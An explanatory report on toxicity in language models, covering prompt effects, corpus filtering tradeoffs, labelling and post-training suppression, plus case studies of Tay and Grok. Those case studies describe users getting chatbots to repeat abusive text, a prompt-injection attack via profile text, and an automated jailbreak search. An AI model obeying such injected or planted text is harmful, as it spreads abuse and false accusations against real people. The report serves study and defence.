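With λ set to 1, training rewards the model for predicting ordinary tokens and for failing to predict the selected ones. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, toxicity probability across all prompts fell from 0.59 to 0.07. Substituting clean documents for those that the Detoxify classifier had scored above 0.25 lowered it only to 0.36.

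The method also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 18.7 to 22.2. Detoxify was used both to select the toxic examples that guided the method and to score the results. A different classifier, built to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotypes, showed a smaller reduction, from 0.56 to 0.23. Toxicity fell on both measures, but the nearly ninefold drop depends partly on the choice of classifier.

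The 2% of tokens did not necessarily cause nearly nine-tenths of the toxicity, because penalising a token trains the model to avoid it, whereas deleting it only removes it from the training data. One of Coalson and colleagues' tests suggests that the model had learned about toxic text and learned to avoid it. They took the average difference between its activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts and used it to steer the model. Adding this difference had no effect, but subtracting it raised the toxicity probability to 1.0, so the model evidently still had the knowledge needed to write abuse.

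Using a small model to score tokens makes computing time less of an obstacle. Scoring a billion tokens with a model of about a billion parameters took 145 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip. Using the small Pythia as a stand-in cut this to 7.5 hours, and the tokens it selected worked nearly as well. At that speed, 1,000 chips could score 15 trillion tokens in about five days. It is unclear whether so small a model can still identify the right tokens for one thousands of times larger, because no model in these experiments had more than 7.5 times as many parameters as its stand-in.

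### Same model, different prompts

GPT-2's toxicity probability rose from 0.48 on harmless prompts to 0.88 on toxic ones, with no change to its weights. Gehman and colleagues found the same pattern in the other four models they tested, including CTRL, a Salesforce model with 1.6 billion parameters. CTRL takes a control token at the start of a text that indicates the kind of writing to produce. The researchers ran it once with the token for web links and once with the token for Wikipedia, and listed the results as two separate models.

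| | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL, web mode | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia mode | 0.44 | 0.82 |

With no other prompt, CTRL's Wikipedia mode was much less toxic than the rest. Gehman and colleagues took this as a sign that models pick up toxicity from their training data, and at one point they describe the Wikipedia version as trained only on Wikipedia. Their account of the set-up doesn't support that description, because they present the two versions as one model with two control tokens. Their introduction also lists CTRL among the models pretrained on the kind of web text they analysed.

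On that reading, the mild unprompted results are evidence about prompts. A single token at the start made the same model produce politer text, because that token had come before encyclopedia articles in training. Adding half a sentence from an angry web page cancelled most of the effect. The result is no reason to think a model trained only on Wikipedia would be nearly as toxic as the others.

Two larger models from the following years responded to prompts in the same way. Google's GLaM, which had 1.2 trillion parameters, generated 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations. In the original human sentences, the second half was slightly less toxic when the first half was more toxic. Much of this contrast comes from how the benchmark's sentences were selected, since they usually have the toxic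 part in only one half, so it does not by itself show that GLaM follows a hostile opening more closely than people do.

Results from Meta's OPT-175B bear on both causes. Like GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, it produced more toxic continuations when given more toxic prompts, but its continuations were more toxic than those of the other two. The increase within each model reflects the prompts, while the difference between OPT and the others reflects something about the models. Meta's researchers suspected that OPT was more toxic because its training data included unmoderated social media posts. That fits the evidence from GPT-2, but it isn't the only possible explanation, because the researchers had tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's commercial service, which they noted elsewhere might have added safety controls of its own.

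### Tracing a single bad reply

A developer who usually can't retrain the model can still rerun it to investigate a bad reply. Rerunning it requires a copy of the model's full input, including the system prompt, the conversation up to that reply and any retrieved documents. It also helps to know the sampling settings and the model version.

Suppose the shop's complaints chatbot has called a customer a timewaster. The developer reruns the same input 200 times and gets 30 rude replies. Removing the delivery driver's note, containing complaints about the customer, reduces the count to 2. Restoring the note and rewriting the customer's angry message politely gives a count of 24. The note is the main trigger, and a filter on retrieved documents would target it. The 2 rude replies that remain without the note could come from the model's own tendency to be rude or from the customer's anger. Running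 the model with neither the note nor the anger would help the developer tell which.

Removing one part at a time can miss a cause when two parts are each enough to produce the problem. If the system prompt also included an instruction to be "brutally honest", deleting the note alone might change little, and the developer would have to remove the parts in pairs. The developer can also run the full input through a different model. If that model stays polite, a better-trained model could have processed the same note without repeating its tone, so the original model's training is partly to blame.

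The wording of the reply can also help identify the source. If the insult appears word for word in a document in the model's input, that document is fairly clearly the source. If it appears nowhere in the input, the developer has to consider the model's weights, or an instruction that encouraged insults without supplying one.

### Tay learned from the people insulting it

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the conversation of a 19-year-old woman. Tay posted a stream of racist and otherwise offensive tweets, and Microsoft took it offline. Two days after the launch, the company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

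Those users could control what Tay tweeted in two ways. One, as Neowin reported, was to tell it to repeat what they had written, and some of the resulting tweets were hateful. In these cases, the prompt contained the whole output, so a model trained only on polite text would have repeated it just as well. Checking either the text users asked Tay to repeat or each tweet before Tay posted it would have caught the most obvious examples.

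Tay also used people's replies to refine its conversational model, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*. Abusive replies were therefore both prompts and training data. Filtering Tay's output could hide the results, but addressing the cause would have required screening conversations before the model learned from them. Cleaning the data Microsoft used before the launch would not have stopped abuse by either route, because the abuse came afterwards.

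It is hard to say how much each route contributed. eWeek describes Tay as parroting users at first and later generating charged conversations of its own. Tay learning from the abuse would explain that order, but so would users getting better at provoking it. Microsoft could have tested these explanations by restoring the launch-day version and replaying the later conversations. If the old version had replied with the same insults, the prompts alone would have been enough to produce them.

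### Grok's new instructions in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI said at the end of that week that an update had introduced outdated code, which made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including posts with extremist views.

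One instruction in the code told Grok to "reply to the post just like a human", Israel National News reported, and another told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* also lists an instruction to understand a post's tone and context. Each instruction might pass a quick review, but combined with an extremist post, they amount to a request to join in. According to xAI, they led Grok to give unethical or controversial opinions in order to engage the user.

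In a statement quoted by Wccftech, the company also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The faulty code had been active for 16 hours. If the weights stayed the same before, during and after that period, the incident was an accidental version of the second kind of test, in which the model is held fixed and the context changes. This is good evidence that the update triggered the posts, but weaker evidence that the model played no part, since a model with different training might not have praised Hitler when given the same instructions and posts. Running the same instructions and posts through several other models would settle that fairly easily.

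Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, gave an earlier and broader account of the causes. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek judged that Grok's training and the material it gathered had probably contributed too. That is compatible with xAI's explanation, which accounts for why the posts appeared that week but not for why the model had the ability and tendency to write them. The company has an obvious interest in blaming code it had already removed.

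If xAI's explanation is right, two filters would have addressed the cause. xAI could have tested the new system prompt on a collection of hostile posts before release and compared the replies with those from the old prompt. It could also have screened the posts that Grok reads, to keep Grok from matching the tone of extremist threads. Screening replies would probably have caught Grok's most explicit posts, since open praise for Hitler isn't difficult to detect, but it would have left the new instructions in place. Filtering the pretraining corpus would have been slow and would not have affected the update.

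xAI said it had removed the code and reworked the system to prevent further abuse.

### The same chatbot in 2026

In March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments, and it replied with racist abuse of Islam and Hinduism, according to a Sky News analysis described in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026). Other posts mocked football disasters, including the crushes at Hillsborough and Heysel. Liverpool FC made formal complaints, according to *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (OECD, 2026). An X executive told a committee of British MPs that there had been "some unacceptable responses" and that engineers were investigating, the radio station Vibe 107.6 reported.

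In this case the users' requests triggered the output, though not in the sense that RealToxicityPrompts measures. A request for a vulgar comment about a football club contains no insult, and a toxicity classifier would probably give it a low score. A blocklist that included "vulgar" would stop it, but would also block students asking whether a Spanish word is vulgar. A filter for this case has to recognise what a message asks for or judge the reply. Training the model to decline such requests would address the other part of the cause, the model's compliance.

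The second case, in August, was more like Tay. Grok posted a false accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination after users got it to repeat text from their profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction or its own words.

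The phrase "prompt-injection glitch" came from Grok, and a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because the explanation is also generated text and the model may have no record of what happened. The presence of the abusive wording in the profiles was better evidence. Screening profile text before it reached the model would have addressed the cause, and so would a rule against repeating such text in public posts. A cleaner training corpus would have made little difference, since a model can copy a sentence from its prompt that was not in its training data.

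## Removing toxic text from a pretraining corpus

Cleaning the pretraining corpus makes the most sense for a model like GPT-2, which wrote toxic text even without a prompt. The developer first decides whether to delete whole sites, documents or single sentences, then chooses a detector and a threshold. After running the filter, the developer reads a sample of the removed text and finds replacement text if the corpus has become too small. Finally, the developer trains a model on the resulting corpus and tests its toxicity and its other abilities.

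### Sites, documents or sentences

Deleting whole sites is the simplest option, since a program only has to compare web addresses with a list. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that FineWeb, a large public corpus, and the training data for Meta's Llama 3 were both filtered this way. Such lists can remove a good deal of pornography, but they miss offensive text on ordinary sites. For example, a local newspaper's site might contain both careful reporting and a comment section full of insults, and a site list can only keep both or delete both.

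Most published experiments score one document at a time, which is harder when documents are long. Because Perspective has a 501-character limit, a filter that submits whole pages may be scoring only their openings. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective on web pages by cutting each page into 500-character pieces and taking the highest score. This can catch an insult near the end of a page, but it also gives the classifier more chances to flag a harmless page. If the classifier wrongly flags one in 200 harmless pieces, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 39% of harmless documents that are 100 pieces long.

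Toxic documents also tend to be long. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that documents in C4 with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as the average. Deleting the most toxic 10% of documents can therefore delete much more than 10% of the text.

Deleting single sentences keeps the rest of the document but can leave it confusing. If a filter removes "The councillor called her neighbours vermin" from a news report, a reader of the next sentence, "She apologised on Friday", can't tell what she apologised for. Coalson and colleagues avoided such gaps by leaving the text intact and penalising individual tokens during training.

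### Four kinds of detector

| Detector | Cost | Typical misses | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site list | Almost nothing per page, but people must keep the list up to date | Abuse on general-purpose sites | Harmless pages on a listed site |
| Blocklist | Very low | Hostility in ordinary words | Medical, historical and literary uses of listed words |
| Small trained classifier | Moderate, since a small model reads every text | Harms and kinds of writing absent from its training examples | Frightening but harmless words, mentions of identity |
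| Labelling by a large language model | Highest by far | Some hateful pages that the instructions don't clearly cover | News reports that describe or quote hate |

Blocklists can flag harmless text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran two lists over samples of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which both C4 and FineWeb come. The list used to clean C4 mostly matched sexual words. The other, a list of hate terms, had "slave" and "married to" among its five most common matches. A filter that removes pages with those matches will delete histories of slavery and wedding announcements. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found that "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

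A blocklist can also delete more text than a classifier for about the same benefit. Longpre and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4, starting from a copy that had not been through the usual blocklist. Applying the blocklist removed 21% of the data and reduced toxic generation by 26%. Filtering out documents that scored above 0.7 on Perspective, a toxicity classifier, removed only 14% of the data and reduced toxic generation by 24%.

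Small classifiers often flag different text for removal. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that, on the same Common Crawl samples, Perspective flagged 459 sentences at a threshold of 0.8, an open tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the classifier that the Allen Institute for AI used for its Dolma corpus flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 36% of those that the Dolma classifier flagged. A developer who switches classifiers changes both what counts as toxic and how strict the filter is.

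Large language models can follow longer and more precise instructions. Mendu and colleagues wrote instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o that distinguish pages that promote a harm from pages that only discuss it, such as medical advice on suicide prevention. They compared its labels with those of two experts on 491 web pages. GPT-4o's recall was 79% and its precision, the share of flagged pages that really were toxic, was 87%, compared with 51% and 80% for Perspective. The comparison is a little unfair to Perspective, because the experts' labels also covered misinformation and illegal activities, which it was not built to detect. On hate and violence alone, GPT-4o's recall was 61% and its precision 73%. Many of its errors involved news reports of hateful statements. The instructions worked much less well with other models of the time, with recall falling to 55% for Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 23%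 for its smaller Gemma 2, so a developer who changes the model has to test the instructions again.

### Training a small classifier on a large model's labels

Labelling all of C4 would mean running a large model on about 365 million documents. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3 million pages, then used 253,000 of them to train a much smaller classifier called HarmFormer. On test pages also labelled by GPT-4o, HarmFormer had a recall of 81% and a precision of 88%. These figures measure how well it copied GPT-4o, including its mistakes. On a set of short texts that OpenAI had published with its own labels, HarmFormer's recall was 84% and its precision 64%.

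Arnett and colleagues used a similar method for books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. An existing classifier had given high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". They scored a few passages themselves, from 0 to 3, for violence and for four kinds of prejudice, then adjusted their instructions to a language model until its scores were close to their own. GPT-3.5 scored too low, while Claude 3 Haiku often scored too high and sometimes refused to answer. Llama 3.1 came closest, so they had it label 2 million passages and trained a small classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of them.

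Only 15 human-scored passages guided all those labels, which is their weak point. Every language model tested too readily gave a violence score to any description of a violent event, and Celadon could easily learn the same error. A few hundred more human scores would have added little work compared with labelling 2 million passages, and would have given a much better check on each of the five scales. The scale from 0 to 3 does have a clear advantage over a single toxicity score, because it lets a developer treat mild prejudice differently from a call for violence.

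### Harmful text in the public corpora

GPT-4o labelled 3 million pages, taken in equal numbers from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues call a page "toxic" if it promotes any of five harms, a much broader definition than rude or disrespectful language.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting any of the five harms | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
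| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual harm | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Discussing a harm without promoting it | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

C4's filters, including its blocklist, seem to have worked well against sexual material but hardly at all against hate. The share of hateful pages is slightly higher in C4 than in raw Common Crawl, but quality filters had removed many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything else. If the 0.3% share of pages that promote hate or violence holds for all of C4, the corpus contains around 1.1 million of them.

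The bottom row shows why a filter based only on alarming words could remove news reports, health advice and histories of riots. C4 and FineWeb have far more pages that discuss a harm than pages that promote one, and the two kinds share much of their vocabulary.

### What developers have used and disclosed

Stranisci and Hardmeier collected 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the methods they described into eight kinds.

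| Method | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Collect pages that people have recommended, for example on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality filter | Keep pages that resemble a trusted collection | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Delete text that a classifier flags | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
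| Rules | Delete text that matches a blocklist or another fixed rule | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| Site list | Delete pages from listed sites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Have people choose sources or label examples | BLOOM, LaMDA, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

The first two methods do not test for toxicity, and quality filters are poor substitutes for a toxicity filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested one that keeps text resembling Wikipedia. It removed 15% of the sentences but left about 90% of those that blocklists or classifiers had flagged as harmful, where random deletion would have left 85%. A second quality filter, modelled on pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed 45% of the sentences and left 69% of the harmful ones, where random deletion would have left 55%. Both filters thus made harmful text a larger share of the corpus.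 Longpre and colleagues likewise found that their models wrote 7% to 11% more toxic text after quality filtering.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, with no mention of a method for filtering harmful text. The developers may well have filtered their data without saying so. Other reports are too vague to be of much use. Google, for instance, reports filtering harmful content from Gemini's data according to its policies, but gives no threshold or share of text removed. The earlier C4 corpus was available in both filtered and unfiltered versions, so anyone could compare them. A few later projects, such as Dolma, have been similarly open, but Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a general trend toward less disclosure and less interest in filtering before training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*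 (2026) describes most pretraining filters as simple rules that remove only a small amount of harmful text.

### Reading what the filter removed

A developer can find many of a filter's mistakes before paying for a training run. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, had two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and decide which they would remove. Two blocklists and two classifiers had already been run on the same sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that these filters flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a description of how a doctor scrapes a wart to examine it.

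The 88.5% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and a set of guard models disagreed. Also, only two students judged the sentences, and they disagreed on 15% of them. A developer can get a fairer estimate by reading removed documents drawn at random. A sample of 200 gives the share of false alarms to within about 7 percentage points. Recording whom the removed text is about is also useful, since most of these filters delete sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men.

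Toxic documents that the filter missed are harder to find because they are rare among the documents it kept. A second detector can narrow the search. MD-Judge, a guard model, flagged 2,948 sentences that all four filters had passed, either for toxicity or for how they represented people. The students disagreed with most of the guard models' labels too, so the 2,948 sentences are better treated as candidates for review than as a count of misses.

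### Three thresholds on C4

Welbl and colleagues trained their 1.4-billion-parameter model on unfiltered C4 and on three filtered versions, which excluded documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively on Perspective. The last two columns give the loss on documents that Perspective rated least toxic (below 0.1) and most toxic (0.5 or above).

| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text |
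|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

These thresholds are very strict. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, so even at the mildest threshold, Perspective had rated about 24 of every 25 deleted documents as more likely harmless than toxic. Filtering still reduced toxicity a good deal. By the same arithmetic as for GPT-2, the lowest average rate of toxic continuations consistent with the results on non-toxic prompts fell from 2.3% to 1.3% at the mildest threshold. The stricter thresholds lowered it to 0.9% and then 0.7%, but the last step required deleting more than half of the remaining documents.

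The model also got worse at predicting text. At a threshold of 0.2, it got worse almost only on toxic text, which a developer would expect and may not mind. At 0.05, it was noticeably worse on harmless text too. Its overall loss was about the same as that of a model less than a third of its size, with 417 million parameters, trained on unfiltered text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. People who read its output noticed little difference in grammar or sense, so a developer who checked only for fluent writing would have missed the decline.

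For this model, 0.2 looks like the best tradeoff. It achieved well over half of the total reduction on non-toxic prompts and barely worsened the prediction of harmless text.

### The effect on recognising toxicity and answering questions

Longpre and colleagues used less strict thresholds but tested a wider range of abilities. The table shows percentage changes from a model trained on their unfiltered C4. The toxic generation figures combine results from RealToxicityPrompts and a test with prompts about gender, race and religion. To measure recognition, the researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and checked how reliably it ranked the toxic ones higher. The question-answering score averages seven categories, including biomedical questions and common sense.

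| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic generation | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Scoring above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scoring above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scoring above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scoring above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Scoring below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

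Stronger filtering reduced toxic generation but also made the models worse at recognising toxicity. The size of this loss varied between tests, which the averages don't show. At the strictest threshold, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on Toxigen, a set of subtle remarks about minorities, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples of hate speech. The larger drop would matter to a company that wants to use the same model to moderate comments.

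The same threshold can remove very different amounts of text in different projects. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of their data by deleting documents that scored above 0.5, while Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of their version of C4 scored that high. Much of the gap could come from pages that C4's blocklist normally deletes, which Longpre and colleagues had kept. The rest might come from differences in how the two teams scored long documents, or from changes to Perspective. Developers who publish a threshold should also publish the share of text it removed.

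### Whether having less text explains the losses

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the lower question-answering scores may be due to the smaller corpus. But every model trained for the same 88,064 steps, or about 185 billion tokens, so those with smaller corpora repeated documents more often. Welbl and colleagues also kept the number of steps the same and saw no sign that their models were overfitting, or memorising the smaller datasets and doing worse on new text.

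The results from quality filters are stronger evidence against this explanation. When Longpre and colleagues removed 27% of C4 for low quality, question-answering performance improved by 1.2%. When they instead removed 27% from the high-quality end, it fell by 3.1%. The toxicity filter removed 24% and lowered performance by 2.0%. So the effect depends on which documents are removed, and a smaller corpus doesn't always produce a worse model.

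This doesn't prove that toxic passages themselves help a model answer questions. Documents with high toxicity scores also scored higher for quality, perhaps because they include stories and books with strong language or sexual scenes. Deleting them removes well-written text along with the insults. Deleting text at random would show the effect of simply having less of it, but none of the filtered versions of C4 were made that way. The researchers also trained only one model for each version, so differences of a point or less could easily be chance.

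A developer who runs short of text after filtering can repeat what is left. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite earlier research in which the benefit of repeating a corpus shrank after about four passes. The version of C4 that kept 61% of its data needs 1.6 passes to supply as much text as one pass through the original, well under four. The version that kept 22% of its documents needs about 4.5, or more if the deleted documents were longer than average. The developer can also loosen the quality filter. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used corpus, keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, so there is plenty of rejected text to reconsider, provided it also goes through the toxicity filter.

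### Larger models

Filtering that helps a small model may hurt a larger one. Mohri and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, with and without common filters for language, repetition and quality. Small models did better on filtered text. But on a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss without filters if they trained for long enough. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped the larger models. The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to keep low-quality text separate from everything else it learns, while in a small model the two interfere.

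No developer can yet follow this advice for the whole web. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection without a filter would start to become worthwhile at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They didn't test any toxicity filters or measure how often their models wrote insults. Their results weaken one argument for strict filtering, that it improves the model in other ways. If the pattern holds, developers of very large models will have to justify a toxicity filter by its effect on toxicity alone.

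Mendu and colleagues have some evidence on that effect in larger models. They had six base models continue passages from web pages. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the results varied little between them. About 1% of continuations promoted hate or violence after a harmless opening, compared with about 7% after an opening that discussed hate or violence neutrally. They also report that toxic openings led to harmful output 76% of the time, but they judged the opening and the continuation together, so a polite continuation could still count as harmful.

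According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Google had filtered Gemma's corpus with both rules and classifiers, so the model produced a fair amount of harmful output despite some filtering. We can't tell how much the filtering helped without a version of Gemma trained on the unfiltered corpus. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports success in filtering out dangerous biological knowledge, but suggests that toxicity may be harder to remove this way because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude.

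## Deciding whether to remove, keep, rewrite or label toxic text

A developer who finds toxic text in a corpus has alternatives to deleting it. Suppose a forum post explains how tenants can get their deposits back, but calls landlords parasites in every paragraph. Deleting the post loses the advice, but keeping it teaches the model the insult too. The developer could also have a language model rewrite the post in civil language, or keep the original and label it as toxic.

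The filtering experiments on C4 tested base models, but most people use models that have also had further training, called post-training. Text that makes a base model ruder could still be worth keeping if it makes the rudeness easier to suppress during post-training.

### Keeping toxic text and suppressing the habit later

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by deliberately adding toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, while the amount of C4 stayed at about 20 billion tokens, so a loss of clean text can't explain the results. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

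They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. The simplest was a written instruction to be respectful. They also steered 30 of each model's 384 attention heads at three strengths. Attention heads are components that carry information between positions in a text. Finally, they tried supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the better-rated of two replies.

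The table compares the clean version with the one whose training text was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is a Perspective score from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The loss figures are for ordinary web text.

| Later treatment | Toxicity, clean | Loss, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 2.60 | 46 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 31 | 2.62 | 25 | 2.62 |
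| Weak steering | 25 | 2.63 | 20 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20 | 2.72 | 14 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13 | 2.88 | 7 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28 | 2.68 | 26 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 30 | 2.71 | 13 | 2.73 |

The 4chan version was much more toxic than the clean version before treatment, as expected. But after every treatment, it had a lower toxicity score than the clean version given the same treatment. A written instruction lowered its score from 46 to 25 but did not lower the clean version's.

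The 4chan version's advantage under strong steering looks larger in this table than it should, because that setting did more damage to it than to the clean version. Its loss of 3.23 corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, compared with 18 for the clean version. The advantage disappears in a fairer comparison, at a similar loss. Medium steering brought the 4chan version to 14 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering brought the clean version to 13 at 2.88. With the same two settings, the 4chan version still did better on ToxiGen, scoring 8 against the clean version's 20. The extra text may have helped more there because ToxiGen is about minorities, who are a frequent target on that 4chan board.

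The best argument for keeping toxic text comes from preference training. After it, the version trained with toxic text scored 13 and the clean version scored 30, with almost equal losses. But preference training hardly affected the clean version, lowering its score only from 31 to 30. A recipe that also worked well on a clean model would be a harder test. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap between the two versions was only two points.

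### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to suppress

Li and colleagues base their explanation on a common theory of how models store concepts. In this theory, each concept has a direction in the model's activations, and because there are many more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. Steering away from one concept then disturbs others. They define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

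entanglement of concept *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the overlap is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical or opposite directions. If the directions for toxicity and slang have an overlap of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units away from slang, and the model starts to write stiffly. If the overlap is 0.2, the activations move only 2 units away from slang.

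A concept that rarely appears in training might not get a direction of its own. Li and colleagues tested this in a tiny model that had to store 12 artificial features in 4 dimensions. When they gave it more examples of the rare features, the entanglement of those features fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

They looked for the same effect in Olmo-1B with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to tell toxic texts from harmless ones using the activations of a single attention head. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the version trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean version. The average difference is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses those heads.

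A clearer representation of toxicity doesn't explain all the results. The models became steadily better at recognising toxicity as the share of 4chan data rose, but steering worked best at 10% and became less effective at higher shares. Perhaps, beyond some point, the model's stronger tendency to write abuse outweighs the benefit of representing it clearly.

### How far to trust the case for keeping

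These models were very small and scored between 31% and 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Perspective was the only measure of toxicity, and two runs per mixture give only a rough idea of how much chance contributed. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that would make the strongly steered models give harmful answers. It succeeded on 38.5% of 200 test requests with the 4chan version and 46% with the clean one. That gap could easily be chance, and the 4chan version had lost much more of its language ability.

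Li and colleagues got the best result with 10% 4chan text, a far larger share of toxic text than GPT-2's corpus or C4 contained. With 5%, preference training lowered the toxicity score to 20, achieving more than half of the improvement seen at 10%. The experiment therefore supports leaving some toxic text in a corpus more than it supports collecting extra. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

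The case for keeping toxic text is weakest when the developer publishes the weights, because users who leave out the steering and the respectful instruction will get the version that scored 46. Preference training stays in the weights, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether its benefit lasts after others fine-tune the model further.

### Labelling toxic text

Another way to keep toxic text is to label it, so that the model can learn what it looks like and when not to write it. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tried this at Nvidia in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They cut a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective. About 4% of the samples scored 0.5 or more, the toxic range, and 35% scored below 0.1, the non-toxic range. The researchers put a short sentence, such as "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post", in front of nine in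 ten of these samples and left the rest of the corpus alone.

During pretraining, the model learns to predict different text after each label, much as CTRL learned a different style for each control token. When the model is in use, the developer puts the non-toxic label before every prompt.

With the label, toxicity probability fell by an average of 61% across four models of 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Replacing all the samples that scored 0.5 or more with harmless text lowered it by only 17%. For a model of 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 70% and 20%. Accuracy on five standard language tests barely changed.

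The filter in this comparison was mild. The threshold of 0.2 that Welbl and colleagues tried on C4 lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by 36%, so a stricter filter would have narrowed the gap but removed more text. The wording of the labels also matters. Prabhumoye and colleagues tried numbers in place of sentences. On the one model where they compared the two numeric schemes, labelling each sample either "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5" reduced toxicity probability by 36%, while using its exact score reduced it by 7%. Exact scores split the training examples among many different labels, which probably left the model with too few examples of each.

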